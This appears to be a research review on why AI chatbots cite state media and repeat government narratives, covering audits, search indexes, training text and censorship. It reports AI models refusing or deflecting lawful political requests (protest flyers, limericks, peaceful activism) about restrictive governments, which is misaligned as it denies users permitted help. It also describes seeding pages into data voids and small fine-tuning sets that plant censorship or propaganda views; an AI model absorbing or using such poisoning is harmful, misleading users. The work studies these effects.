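These percentages don't show whether assistants are worse than the search engines they replace. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a direct comparison in July 2026. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, supplied 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed it was true, then put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

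On average, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. NPR also counted how often each product failed to challenge a false claim at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the claim uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines.

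The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned outlets about as often as the search engines linked to them. The comparison may make the chatbots look slightly better than they are, because one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex. But the similar rates suggest that much of the state media in AI answers comes from the web results.

AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the false claims, but Bing's did not. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some answers NPR marked as failures contained useful context.

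| Audit | Questions | Sources counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 answers in five western European languages | Russian state-attributed sites | 18% of answers |
| FDD | About 180 English questions, three chatbots | State-aligned outlets from several countries, including Al Jazeera | 57%, probably of questions |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 answers in English | The Pravda network only | 8% of answers |
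| NPR | 30 English questions, six chatbots | State-controlled and state-aligned sites | About the same rate as search links |

The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different outlets and asked different questions. None of the figures is an estimate of how often an ordinary user sees state media, because all four audits focused on subjects that governments spread propaganda about.

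An assistant can also cite a page without accepting its claims. Of the 34 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found links to the Pravda network, only four used the links to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claims were unverified or came from disinformation outlets, but about a third presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers where it failed to debunk a claim. Those sources may have misled it, or few other sources may have covered those claims.

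### Paywalls and blocked crawlers

FDD says state media are prominent mainly because Western newspapers use paywalls and block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore the request.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on thousands of websites. Among sites that had one, 60% of reputable news sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay away. The share for reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023. The study sorted websites by accuracy, not by government control, so it supports FDD's explanation only indirectly.

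Some of these crawlers collect text to train models, and blocking them does not directly stop an assistant from finding a page. Blocking the crawlers that fetch pages for live answers matters more. FDD cites a finding from the public relations firm BuzzStream that 71% of major news sites block them. That figure, from BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, counts any site that blocks at least one such crawler, according to Search Engine Journal. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that 24 of the 50 biggest sites still allowed the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT users. The newspapers are therefore more open to assistants than FDD's wording suggests.

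Blocking also doesn't reliably prevent citations. BuzzStream later examined news sites that block these crawlers, and PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations* discusses why AI products still cite them. Some crawlers may ignore the file. Articles may also reach assistants through Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, although about 70% of the sites in the study blocked its crawler too. Or a newspaper may block OpenAI's crawler but let ordinary search engines index its pages, so an assistant that buys results from one of those engines can still find the article.

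The BBC blocks AI crawlers and has threatened legal action over scraping. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude never did and GPT-5 almost never did. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, because other outlets had reported most of the same facts. The block did little to hide the facts, but it changed which outlet's version the chatbot read. The choice of outlet could matter much more in a language where the state owns the other outlets.

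Access to independent reporting doesn't keep state media out of an assistant's answers, either. In ISD's test, Grok cited Russian state sources in 6 of its 15 answers about Ukrainian conscription (40%). ISD ran its test several months before Suzgun and colleagues, so Grok may have changed in between. But access to independent reporting also can't explain why the same chatbots cited more state media when ISD made the questions more loaded.

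### Data voids and deliberate seeding

Loaded questions may get worse sources because they lead to data voids, where a search has few reliable pages to find. Thousands of independent articles discuss NATO's role in Ukraine, but few discuss the claim that NATO is using Ukraine to change the regime in Russia. A search for that claim mostly finds pages written by people who believe it. ISD also suggests that data voids may explain why some topics produced more Russian sources than others.

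A more alarming explanation is that Russia plants pages for AI systems to find, a practice researchers call seeding or "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network about a third of the time. The network seemed suited to seeding. It had 150 websites and published no original content, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a French government agency's count of over 190 websites and reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

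A planted page can influence an assistant's answers by entering the model's training text, even with search turned off, or by turning up in a live search. TildeOpen's developers addressed the first route by removing the Pravda network and other websites under EU sanctions from their model's training text. An assistant built on the model could still find those websites through live search.

Alyukov and colleagues designed their study to test NewsGuard's claim. They criticised the company for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim but rejected it. Of their own 13 questions, five came from NewsGuard, three were about broad claims that the press had widely debunked, and five were about narrow claims that appeared only in Pravda stories. One broad question was whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and one narrow question was whether the Pentagon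 supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers linking to the Pravda network |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Only 5% of all answers supported a false claim. The researchers argue that if the seeding had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. The links appeared only in answers to obscure questions, so they conclude that the chatbots used Pravda because few other sources were available. ISD's results are consistent with a small role for the network, since only two links in its test led to Pravda sites.

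The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because a planted page is most likely to be read where it has no competition. The researchers accept this possibility but consider it unlikely, because Pravda translates pro-Kremlin articles in bulk and does not concentrate on obscure subjects. It remains possible, though, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without choosing them. An article in Ridl similarly argues that the results do not contradict NewsGuard's broader finding.

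Two details also limit what the 8% figure can show. Almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot, so the figure may reflect Microsoft's search results more than chatbots in general. The chatbots could answer without searching, according to the study's methods appendix, so some answers may have contained no Pravda links simply because the chatbot never searched.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) later tested directly whether planted pages can work. The researchers published one page on each of 56 subjects with little reliable coverage, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Content from the page or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers, and only 26.8% of those answers included a warning. The 31% does not apply to ordinary searches, because the questions included terms that users would search for only if someone had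 already suggested them. The experiment shows that an attacker would not need millions of articles, but it does not show that any government has seeded assistants successfully.

Data voids and seeding are therefore better understood as parts of the same process. When few sources cover a subject, whoever publishes on it fills the gap, deliberately or not. Consistent with this, NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, finds that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

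Censorship can create the same scarcity even for major news, and a government's own outlets then fill the search results without anyone planting pages for AI. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, well-known subjects were safe because the English-language press had covered and debunked the claims, but readers of a heavily censored language can't count on such coverage.

### Languages in which one government controls most of the news

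ISD's finding that language made little difference does not extend to Russian, Chinese or Persian. The languages it tested (English, Spanish, French, German and Italian) all have a large independent press, and Russian state outlets are a small foreign minority in each. The test therefore hardly varied government control of the press and could not measure its effect.

The chatbots often cited the same sources whatever the language of the question. The Russian sources they cited for Spanish and Italian questions were mostly in English. ChatGPT cited the same English RT article, reposted on an obscure Azerbaijani website, in answers to Italian, Spanish and German questions. When chatbots rely on English pages in every language, changing the language of the question will make little difference to how often they cite Russian outlets.

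To see how much an answer could depend on the local press, suppose an assistant picks five pages at random in the language of the question. If 5% of German pages about the war come from Russian state outlets, the assistant will read at least one of them 23% of the time, but it will almost never read only state pages. If 80% of the pages in Russian come from state outlets, it will almost always read at least one, and 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>) it will read nothing else. An audit in Russian should therefore count the answers that cite no independent source, since nearly every answer would cite at least one state source.

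The limited evidence on these languages is mixed. Suzgun and colleagues found English pages among the top sources for Russian questions, which would make an assistant less dependent on Russian state media than the example assumes. In Samokhodskyi's test, which had only seven questions, the Western chatbots never endorsed Kremlin propaganda in Russian. But NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which AI models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. That study concerns the tone of answers, not the websites they cite, so the slant may come from the models' training.

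Researchers have also run an audit in Persian. The tests in Russian and Chinese do not separate the effect of language from that of country. An auditor could begin to do so by asking the same questions in Russian from Riga and from Moscow, with search on and then off. If the answers differed between the two cities only when search was on, the likely cause would be different search results in each city.

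## Separating the search index from the model

When an assistant repeats a government's account, it may have found that account in its search results or learned it in training. Researchers can separate these causes by changing the search system while keeping the model and questions the same. Gazzetta, an online publication, and Factnameh, a Persian fact-checking site, did this in August 2026 with questions about Iran.

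Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* describes prompts on six topics, including the nuclear programme, hijab and the 2022 protests. The researchers asked about each topic in six ways. One prompt was neutral, one asked about the future, one used the state's vocabulary, one used the opposition's, and two asked whether a state or an opposition claim was true. This gave 36 Persian prompts, and they added 12 in English for comparison.

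In one arm of the audit, five models used native search, the system each model's provider has connected to it. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot. In the other arm, these five and two more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max, all used the same American search index, Exa. The researchers ran every prompt twice, which produced 480 answers with native search and 672 with Exa, or 1,152 in total.

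Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers without seeing which model had written them. An answer got 1 if it followed the Iranian state's narrative, 2 if it was balanced and 3 if it challenged that narrative. A refusal would have scored 0, but no model refused.

### The index that nobody chose

The August audit replaced an earlier one that had accidentally mixed the effects of the model with those of the search index. In January and April 2026, the researchers published results for six models accessed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. They turned on web search and left the settings at their defaults. OpenRouter used native search for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and xAI. For all others, including DeepSeek and Mistral, it used Exa without saying so.

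Gazzetta took down its first two reports, which had described DeepSeek's choice of sources as distinctive and wrongly speculated that it searched an index centred on Baidu. DeepSeek had never searched a Chinese index. The reports had also found that DeepSeek and Gemini retrieved similar sources, but they had actually compared Exa with a Gemini search that rarely ran.

For the new audit, the researchers chose a setting that returns an error if native search is unavailable. The same mistake could affect any audit that reaches models through an intermediary. If an auditor made it while testing DeepSeek and found few Chinese state sources, the result would not be evidence about the search in DeepSeek's own app.

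### What a shared index changed

| | Native search | Shared index (Exa) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 7 |
| Average scores, lowest to highest | 2.42 to 2.61 | 2.42 to 2.50 |
| Gap between opposition and state wording | 0.67 to 1.08 points | Up to 1.5 points |
| Overlap in websites cited when the same prompt ran twice | 13–31% | 78–88% |

The models' average scores spanned 0.20 points with native search (before rounding) and 0.08 with the shared index. Gazzetta concludes that much of what its first reports had attributed to the models themselves came from the search layer.

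Chance alone could explain the differences among the seven scores on the shared index. Depending on the model and the arm, between 4% and 21% of prompts got a different score on the second run. If 21% of prompts shifted by one point, the scores of seven identical models would typically span about 0.09 points, and those of five would span about 0.08. The native spread of 0.20 is harder to explain by chance.

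But a model that always gives balanced answers can have the same average score as one that agrees with whoever is asking. To measure how much answers depend on the wording of the question, the researchers compared pro-government prompts such as "Tell me how Iran's enemies exploited..." with opposition prompts such as "Tell me why the case galvanized millions...". With native search, the opposition wording raised scores by 0.67 points for Claude and 1.08 for Kimi, with the other models in between.

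With the shared index, the gap grew for almost every model and reached 1.5 points for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. Gazzetta attributes this to Exa's keyword matching, which means that a prompt in the state's vocabulary brings up pages that use it, and the models follow those pages. Gemini's gap was at most 1.08 points with native search, so switching search systems added at least 0.4 points.

According to Gazzetta, the gap varied threefold between models on the shared index, which would put the smallest gap at about 0.5 points. The models' gaps therefore differed by up to 1 point on the shared index, but by only 0.41 points with native search. By this measure, sharing an index made the models less alike, so the model matters more than the averages suggest.

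The wording of the question also mattered more than the index. Claude averaged 2.61 with its own search and 2.50 with Exa, a difference of 0.11, while the wording changed its answers with its own search by 0.67.

The audit's comparison measures the effect of changing the whole search system, including the queries, not just the index. With native search, a model usually writes its own queries and may decide not to search at all. The high overlap between runs suggests that with Exa the models received mostly the same pages each time.

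### Where the Persian pages came from

Only 88 of the 1,152 answers (7.6%) followed the Iranian state's narrative, and 63 of those came from prompts that used the state's vocabulary. One reason may be that few of the cited pages came from Iranian state-linked or licensed domestic sources. Gazzetta coded each website by who controls and funds it, and these sources together made up less than 16% of each model's citations on the shared index. The most-cited source was BBC Persian, with 686 citations, followed by the exile broadcaster Iran International, with 247.

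Foreign governments and exiles publish a great deal in Persian, so it is a poor example of a language in which one government supplies most of what an assistant reads, at least when the assistant searches an American index. Results could be very different for a language without such outlets, or for an index built inside Iran.

The audit did not measure a Chinese search index, although many people use Chinese assistants. DeepSeek's API had no web search in August 2026, and the researchers tested Qwen only with Exa. Kimi's built-in search may have used a Chinese index, but Moonshot's API does not return the URLs of the pages Kimi read, so the researchers could not check.

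The scores also come from a single day, August 14, and no human checked the judge's scoring. The judge was a Claude model, and Claude had the highest average score in both arms. Claude's lead on the shared index was negligible, which is some evidence against favouritism, but only human scoring could rule it out.

### Questions that never reach a search engine

Gemini used its native search in only 21% of the Persian runs (15 of 72), compared with 54% of the English ones (13 of 24). If the runs were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100 tests, but the evidence is weaker than that because each prompt ran twice.

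Most of Gemini's Persian answers in the native arm therefore came from its training, even though search was on. For Gemini, comparing the two arms was closer to comparing search mostly off with search on. Reading live pages made little difference to its overall stance on Iran (its average changed by no more than 0.08 points), but it made Gemini more sensitive to loaded wording.

Kimi searched for 84 of its 96 native answers, so not all the models searched rarely. Assistants can also search more in other languages than in English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave four models 296 harmful requests in seven languages, told them to consult the web, and provided a tool for opening pages. The models used the tool for 15.4% of the English requests and for 24.4% to 59.1% of the requests in the other languages. One of the four models was Gemini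 2.5 Flash, an older Gemini model.

The difference may come from the kind of request. A model that refuses a harmful request doesn't need to open a web page, and companies may have trained their models to refuse more reliably in English. An ordinary question about Iranian inflation gives a model no reason to refuse. An auditor therefore has to measure how often an assistant searches the web, by kind of question as well as by language.

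An answer written without a search depends on the model's training text, which a government may have influenced too.

### State media in training text

*State media control influences large language models*, published by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *Nature* in May 2026, tested whether government control of the press affects what models learn. The researchers used 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkey and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. One country's press is likely to supply much of the political text in such a language.

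The researchers asked two GPT and two Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in English and in the local language. They translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language, and a language model then chose the answer more favourable to the country.

In countries with little press freedom, answers in the local language were usually more favourable than those in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local one was slightly more critical. The pattern remained when the researchers compared local-language answers with Spanish or Chinese ones instead of English. They also asked about the United States and China in the same local languages, and the results suggest that the models weren't simply more positive about every country in those languages.

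Turkmenistan and Norway differ in many ways besides press freedom, so this comparison cannot establish the cause. The 37 countries also exclude Iran, Russia and China. For China, the researchers ran separate studies of how state media could get into a model and change its answers.

The researchers began with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text taken from the web. They compared these with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They counted a match when two documents shared many five-word sequences.

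About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%. Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia's website by 41 to 1, but this ratio compares documents identified by copied text with documents identified by web address. When they used the same method to find text copied from Wikipedia, the ratio was 12 to 1.

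Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web. Removing state media sites from the training text, as TildeOpen's developers did with the Pravda network, would therefore leave most of the copied text in place.

Companies don't publish their training text, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The phrases from state media were probably in the models' training text.

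### Whether the text changes the answers

A model can memorise propaganda without adopting its views, so the researchers tested the effect on views directly. They further trained versions of Llama 2, an open model originally trained on very little Chinese, on different sets of Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects, and a third on ordinary web pages.

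When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy, while the version trained on web pages still answered that China is an autocracy.

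This is the only one of the six studies that controlled a model's training data, so it is the strongest evidence that the text itself changes answers. It may exaggerate the effect, because documents used late in training influence a model more. The scripted articles came near the end of Llama's training, whereas commercial models train on such articles mixed in with everything else.

The researchers then looked for the same effect in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to questions about China, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

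With a language model as judge, the share for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The result also held for questions that real users had asked ChatGPT about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example of the difference, in which ChatGPT told the researchers in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

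The researchers ran most of these audits in 2024 and early 2025, on models that companies have since replaced. Messing, one of the study's authors, later helped repeat several of the tests on newer models. Across 38 countries, press freedom and the favourability of local-language answers correlated at −0.89. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases, so they may absorb more of what governments publish.

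In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. The portrayals differed by the region where the model was developed and by the language of the question.

Censorship can also influence a model through what is missing from its training text. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) calls this censorship bias and reports evidence of it in every model tested. It resembles inherited filtering, but the gap is in the training text rather than the search index. Switching to an unfiltered search engine might fill the gap if the assistant decides to search, but the model may not recognise that anything is missing.

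### Companies' own rules

Developers first train a model on text, then train it further on how to respond, including what to refuse. Both stages can make an answer more favourable to a government, and turning off search does not separate their effects.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu tried to separate the search index from the model by comparing languages and companies. They asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 the same 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36% and GPT-4o never.

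Pan and Xu conclude that training text can't fully explain the gap in refusals between Chinese companies' models and others. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, asking in English should have removed most of them. The models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between the two groups of models. That gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu conclude that government rules for AI companies may be an important cause, though they caution that their comparison does not prove it.

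Training text and company rules may therefore produce different kinds of slant. Waight and colleagues found that answers were more or less favourable depending on the language. Pan and Xu found that refusals depended more on who had built the model than on the language.

### DeepSeek R1 in four languages

DeepSeek's R1 model gives clearer evidence of trained censorship because anyone can download it and run it without DeepSeek's website or filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on subjects sensitive in China. They discarded any that three other models classified as unsafe and kept only those that R1 censored. They also translated the prompts into three other languages.

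| Language | Prompts that R1 censored |
|---|---|
| English | 100%, because of how the researchers chose the prompts |
| Chinese | 99.6% |
| Korean | 81.3% |
| Persian | 61.2% |

The censorship rate was likely to fall somewhat in any other language, because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 censored in English. But it hardly fell in Chinese, so the lower rates in Korean and Persian probably reflect a real difference between languages. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have emphasized those languages less when it trained R1 to censor.

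In English, 97.3% of the censored responses were stock answers praising China or its policies rather than refusals, and they lacked the visible reasoning that R1 normally writes first. For example, a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement produced a statement that Taiwan has always belonged to China. In an assistant with web search, such an answer could look like a summary of Chinese state media.

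DeepSeek's V3 model, which contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4% of the same prompts. The two models probably learned from much of the same text, which suggests that the difference came from later training. The researchers also showed that a small amount of such training can be enough. After they added 30 censored examples about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for another model, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

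DeepSeek's censorship did not show up in Gazzetta's audit, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as the American models on the shared index. But in Messing's comparison of nine newer models, it gave the most favourable answers about China in both English and Chinese. Gazzetta's audit was about Iran, which is a less sensitive subject than Taiwan for a Chinese company. A shared-index audit about Taiwan might have found much larger differences between the models.

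Some models refuse questions most often in a language other than their developer's own. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which tested models with questions about political figures, the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused very often in Russian. But DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often in Arabic, and the GPT and Claude models refused more often in Chinese. Some apparent refusals were statements that the model had no information about the person, so a high rate may also reflect a lack of training text.

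### Refusals to criticise restrictive governments

Western models can also refuse requests about countries whose laws don't bind their developers. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The researchers asked in English, from an Australian IP address, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders in ten places.

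Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five places, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
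|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Writing a limerick doesn't require a web search, so these refusals almost certainly come from the models, not a search index. The large differences between models show that the refusals are avoidable. Google's two models behaved differently, although the company presumably trained both on similar text.

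The Oversight Board's figures for individual models are not entirely consistent. The text of its report says Gemini 3 Flash never refused, but a separate table gives the model a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan. The table would match the text if its Google and DeepSeek labels were swapped. The figures for Claude are consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places.

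Taiwan does not punish such criticism, so Taiwanese law can't explain that result. The model may have learned to treat any topic related to a dispute with China as risky. The Board could not determine whether training text, safety training or deliberate restrictions caused the refusals. The models' own explanations don't help much, because they often cited a rule against criticising any world leader, yet the same models then produced a flyer about Donald Trump.

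Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a tighter comparison in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They changed only the city names and the name of the government in requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of those about a foreign democracy. Four American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy.

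When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the Chinese models often avoided the request without refusing it, for example by directing the user to official channels. These deflections made up 23% of their answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An audit that counts only refusals would miss them, and in an assistant with web search they would look much like the vague answers that a filtered index can produce.

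### Which comparisons separate the causes

No single comparison separates all the causes of a slanted answer. Each one keeps some parts of the system the same and changes others.

| Comparison | Used by | What it isolates | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same index | Gazzetta | Differences between models | Training text from company rules |
| Same model, different search systems | Gazzetta | The search system as a whole | The index from ranking and queries |
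| Same model, search on and off | Suzgun and colleagues | The overall effect of searching | The index from ranking and queries |
| Same model, different languages, no search | Waight and colleagues | Slant from training | Training text from company rules |
| Same open model, extra documents | Waight and colleagues | The effect of those documents | Nothing within the test, but commercial models may differ |
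| Same request, different country | Liu and colleagues | Sensitivity to the country | Training text from company rules |
| Related models, different later training | Naseh and colleagues | Roughly, the later training | Censorship training from other changes |

An ordinary audit, in which a deployed assistant is asked one question in each language with search on, can't distinguish between these causes. Samokhodskyi's test of Yandex's Alice had the same limitation, except that some answers were overwritten, which pointed to an output filter.

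Suzgun and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to explain why chatbots cited English sources for questions about news in other languages. English outlets might dominate the coverage, the model's training might bias it towards English sources, the search engine might rank English pages higher, or the model might write queries that favour them. An auditor can't distinguish between the last two explanations by turning search off, and would need to obtain the model's queries and send them directly to the search engine.

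The causes also interact, so search doesn't account for a fixed share of the slant in an answer. In Gazzetta's audit, the effect of the question's wording depended on the search system, and the effect of the search system depended on the model.

None of these studies directly tested inherited filtering, which requires comparing a filtered index with an unfiltered version of the same index. Citizen Lab's 2023 results suggest a way to do it, because Bing limited some searches to approved sites in mainland China but not in Canada. An auditor could run the same queries in both places, save the results, and give each set to the same model with the same question and live search turned off. Most of the difference between the answers would then come from the filter and from Bing's ordinary local ranking. Repeating the test with harmless queries could show how much the ranking contributes.

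## Tracking where each source comes from

An auditor can run the same question on two search indexes, but someone reading a single answer has only its links. A link shows a web address and usually a headline, but not who owns or funds the site or whether the article first appeared elsewhere. An assistant could supply this information if it kept a provenance record, an account of where each retrieved page came from.

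In ISD's audit, ChatGPT cited an RT article accusing Ukrainian forces of war crimes, but linked to a copy on an Azerbaijani website. Maristany de las Casas points out that the link looked authoritative because it appeared beside verified reports on the subject. A full provenance record for that page would include RT as the original publisher and the Azerbaijani website as the host.

| Field | Entry for the reposted RT article |
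|---|---|
| Publisher | The Azerbaijani website |
| Owner and funder | Whoever runs and pays for that website |
| Original source | RT, which the Russian state controls |
| Search index | The index that returned the page, which OpenAI does not name |
| Search query | The words, language and location that ChatGPT sent |
| Time | When ChatGPT retrieved the page |

With this record, an assistant could label the source in its answer, rank it lower or exclude it. FDD wants each AI company to build its own list of state-aligned outlets with help from regional experts, label those outlets and rank them lower, especially when independent sources exist. Maristany de las Casas prefers a list that companies share, and wants them to either block Russian state sources or explain who owns them. Many of the sources in ISD's audit are under EU sanctions, but it isn't clear how those sanctions apply to a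 chatbot's citations.

Blocking state sources can keep an assistant from quoting official claims and answering them. When Claude used its own search in Gazzetta's audit, about 9% of its citations went to Iranian state-linked or licensed domestic sources, and it cited state documents largely to rebut them. Blocking by publisher also resembles the soft censorship that Citizen Lab found on Bing in China, where only sites on an approved list could appear. A short list of banned propaganda outlets is far less restrictive, but users would still need to see it to judge whether it was fair.

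### Reposts, mirrors and anonymous sites

Comparing the text might have caught the Azerbaijani copy, which a list of RT's own web addresses would have missed. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024), a project of the German Marshall Fund, worked with ISD and the University of Amsterdam on a tool that searches the web for copies of an article. They ran more than 1,500 RT articles from 2023 through it and found about 400 websites that had republished some of them, including fake local newspapers and sites about spirituality. The Alliance later connected the tool to its tracker of Russian state media to keep finding new copies.

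Matching text does not show who copied whom. RT and a small newspaper may both have printed the same news agency story, so a system would also need publication dates. Rewritten or translated copies would be harder to find.

Iran International has the opposite problem, because one of its real addresses looks fake. Its main address is iranintl.com, but Exa also gave all seven models in Gazzetta's audit pages from lranintl.com, which begins with a lower-case L. The researchers first took this for an impostor, but it was the outlet's own mirror, a copy of the site that Iranians can open when the main address is blocked. A system that rejected lookalike addresses would have removed a genuine exile outlet because it was evading censorship. Iran International could publish a list of its mirrors, but Iran's censors could use the same list to block them.

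Some sites have no identifiable owner. The models cited a Persian digital-rights watchdog 28 times, although its site was registered only in mid-2025 and named no operator. They cited an anonymous collection of Iranian government documents 23 times. A third site used the name of Human Rights Watch but had no connection with it. Gazzetta left these and other sites unclassified, and together they made up 7.3% of citations, or about 360 of 4,919. Iranian dissidents and intelligence officers both have reasons to publish anonymously, so a system that trusts or distrusts all anonymous sites will be wrong about some of them.

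Sometimes the assistant's own software hides the publisher. Google's search tool for Gemini gives developers links that redirect through a Google address and expire within days. An auditor who saved only these links might be unable to identify any of the publishers a week later. Gazzetta's software avoided this problem by following each link as soon as it arrived and saving the real address.

A provenance record also has to identify a page's actual origin, even when the page claims a different one. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine.

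### Databases of state media

An assistant could take some owners and funders from existing databases. The best known is probably State Media Monitor, from the Media and Journalism Research Center. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* explains how it classifies outlets by three factors:

- Funding counts as mainly from the state if direct state support makes up at least half of the outlet's annual budget.
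- Governance counts as state-dominated if the government owns most of the outlet or appoints most of its board on political grounds.
- Editorial control depends on whether journalists can make their own decisions about coverage.

Combinations of these factors produce seven categories, from state-controlled to independent public media. State Media Monitor's *Methodology* counts a legal guarantee of independence only if it works in practice.

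The November 2026 edition of State Media Monitor's *Global Study* covers 588 state and public media entries in 168 jurisdictions and classifies 493 of them (83.8%) as controlled or captured by governments or allied interests. The database leaves out ordinary private outlets, so the 83.8% figure is not a share of all news media.

Private outlets that a government controls through friendly owners are the hardest to classify. State Media Monitor cites Hungary, where the government reportedly controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation without officially owning any of them. A record that listed only legal owners would show these outlets as private.

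Before an assistant can use a database of organisations, someone also has to match each organisation to its web addresses. NPR checked its links against State Media Monitor and a list of domains that an ISD researcher had built from it. For covert Russian sites, NPR also used lists from the companies CheckFirst and Recorded Future and from the French government.

### The dispute over Al Jazeera and the BBC

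| | Al Jazeera | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| FDD | State-aligned | Independent |
| State Media Monitor | State-controlled | Independent public |
| Gazzetta | Foreign-state-funded | BBC Persian is foreign-state-funded; the main BBC site is international media |

FDD and Gazzetta disagree less than the table suggests, because FDD asks who directs an outlet, while Gazzetta's label records who funds it. The BBC's international service can be both state-funded and independent. According to State Media Monitor's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)*, Britain's foreign ministry gave the service £137 million in 2025/26. The ministry and the BBC agree on which languages the service broadcasts in, under terms that protect its editorial independence.

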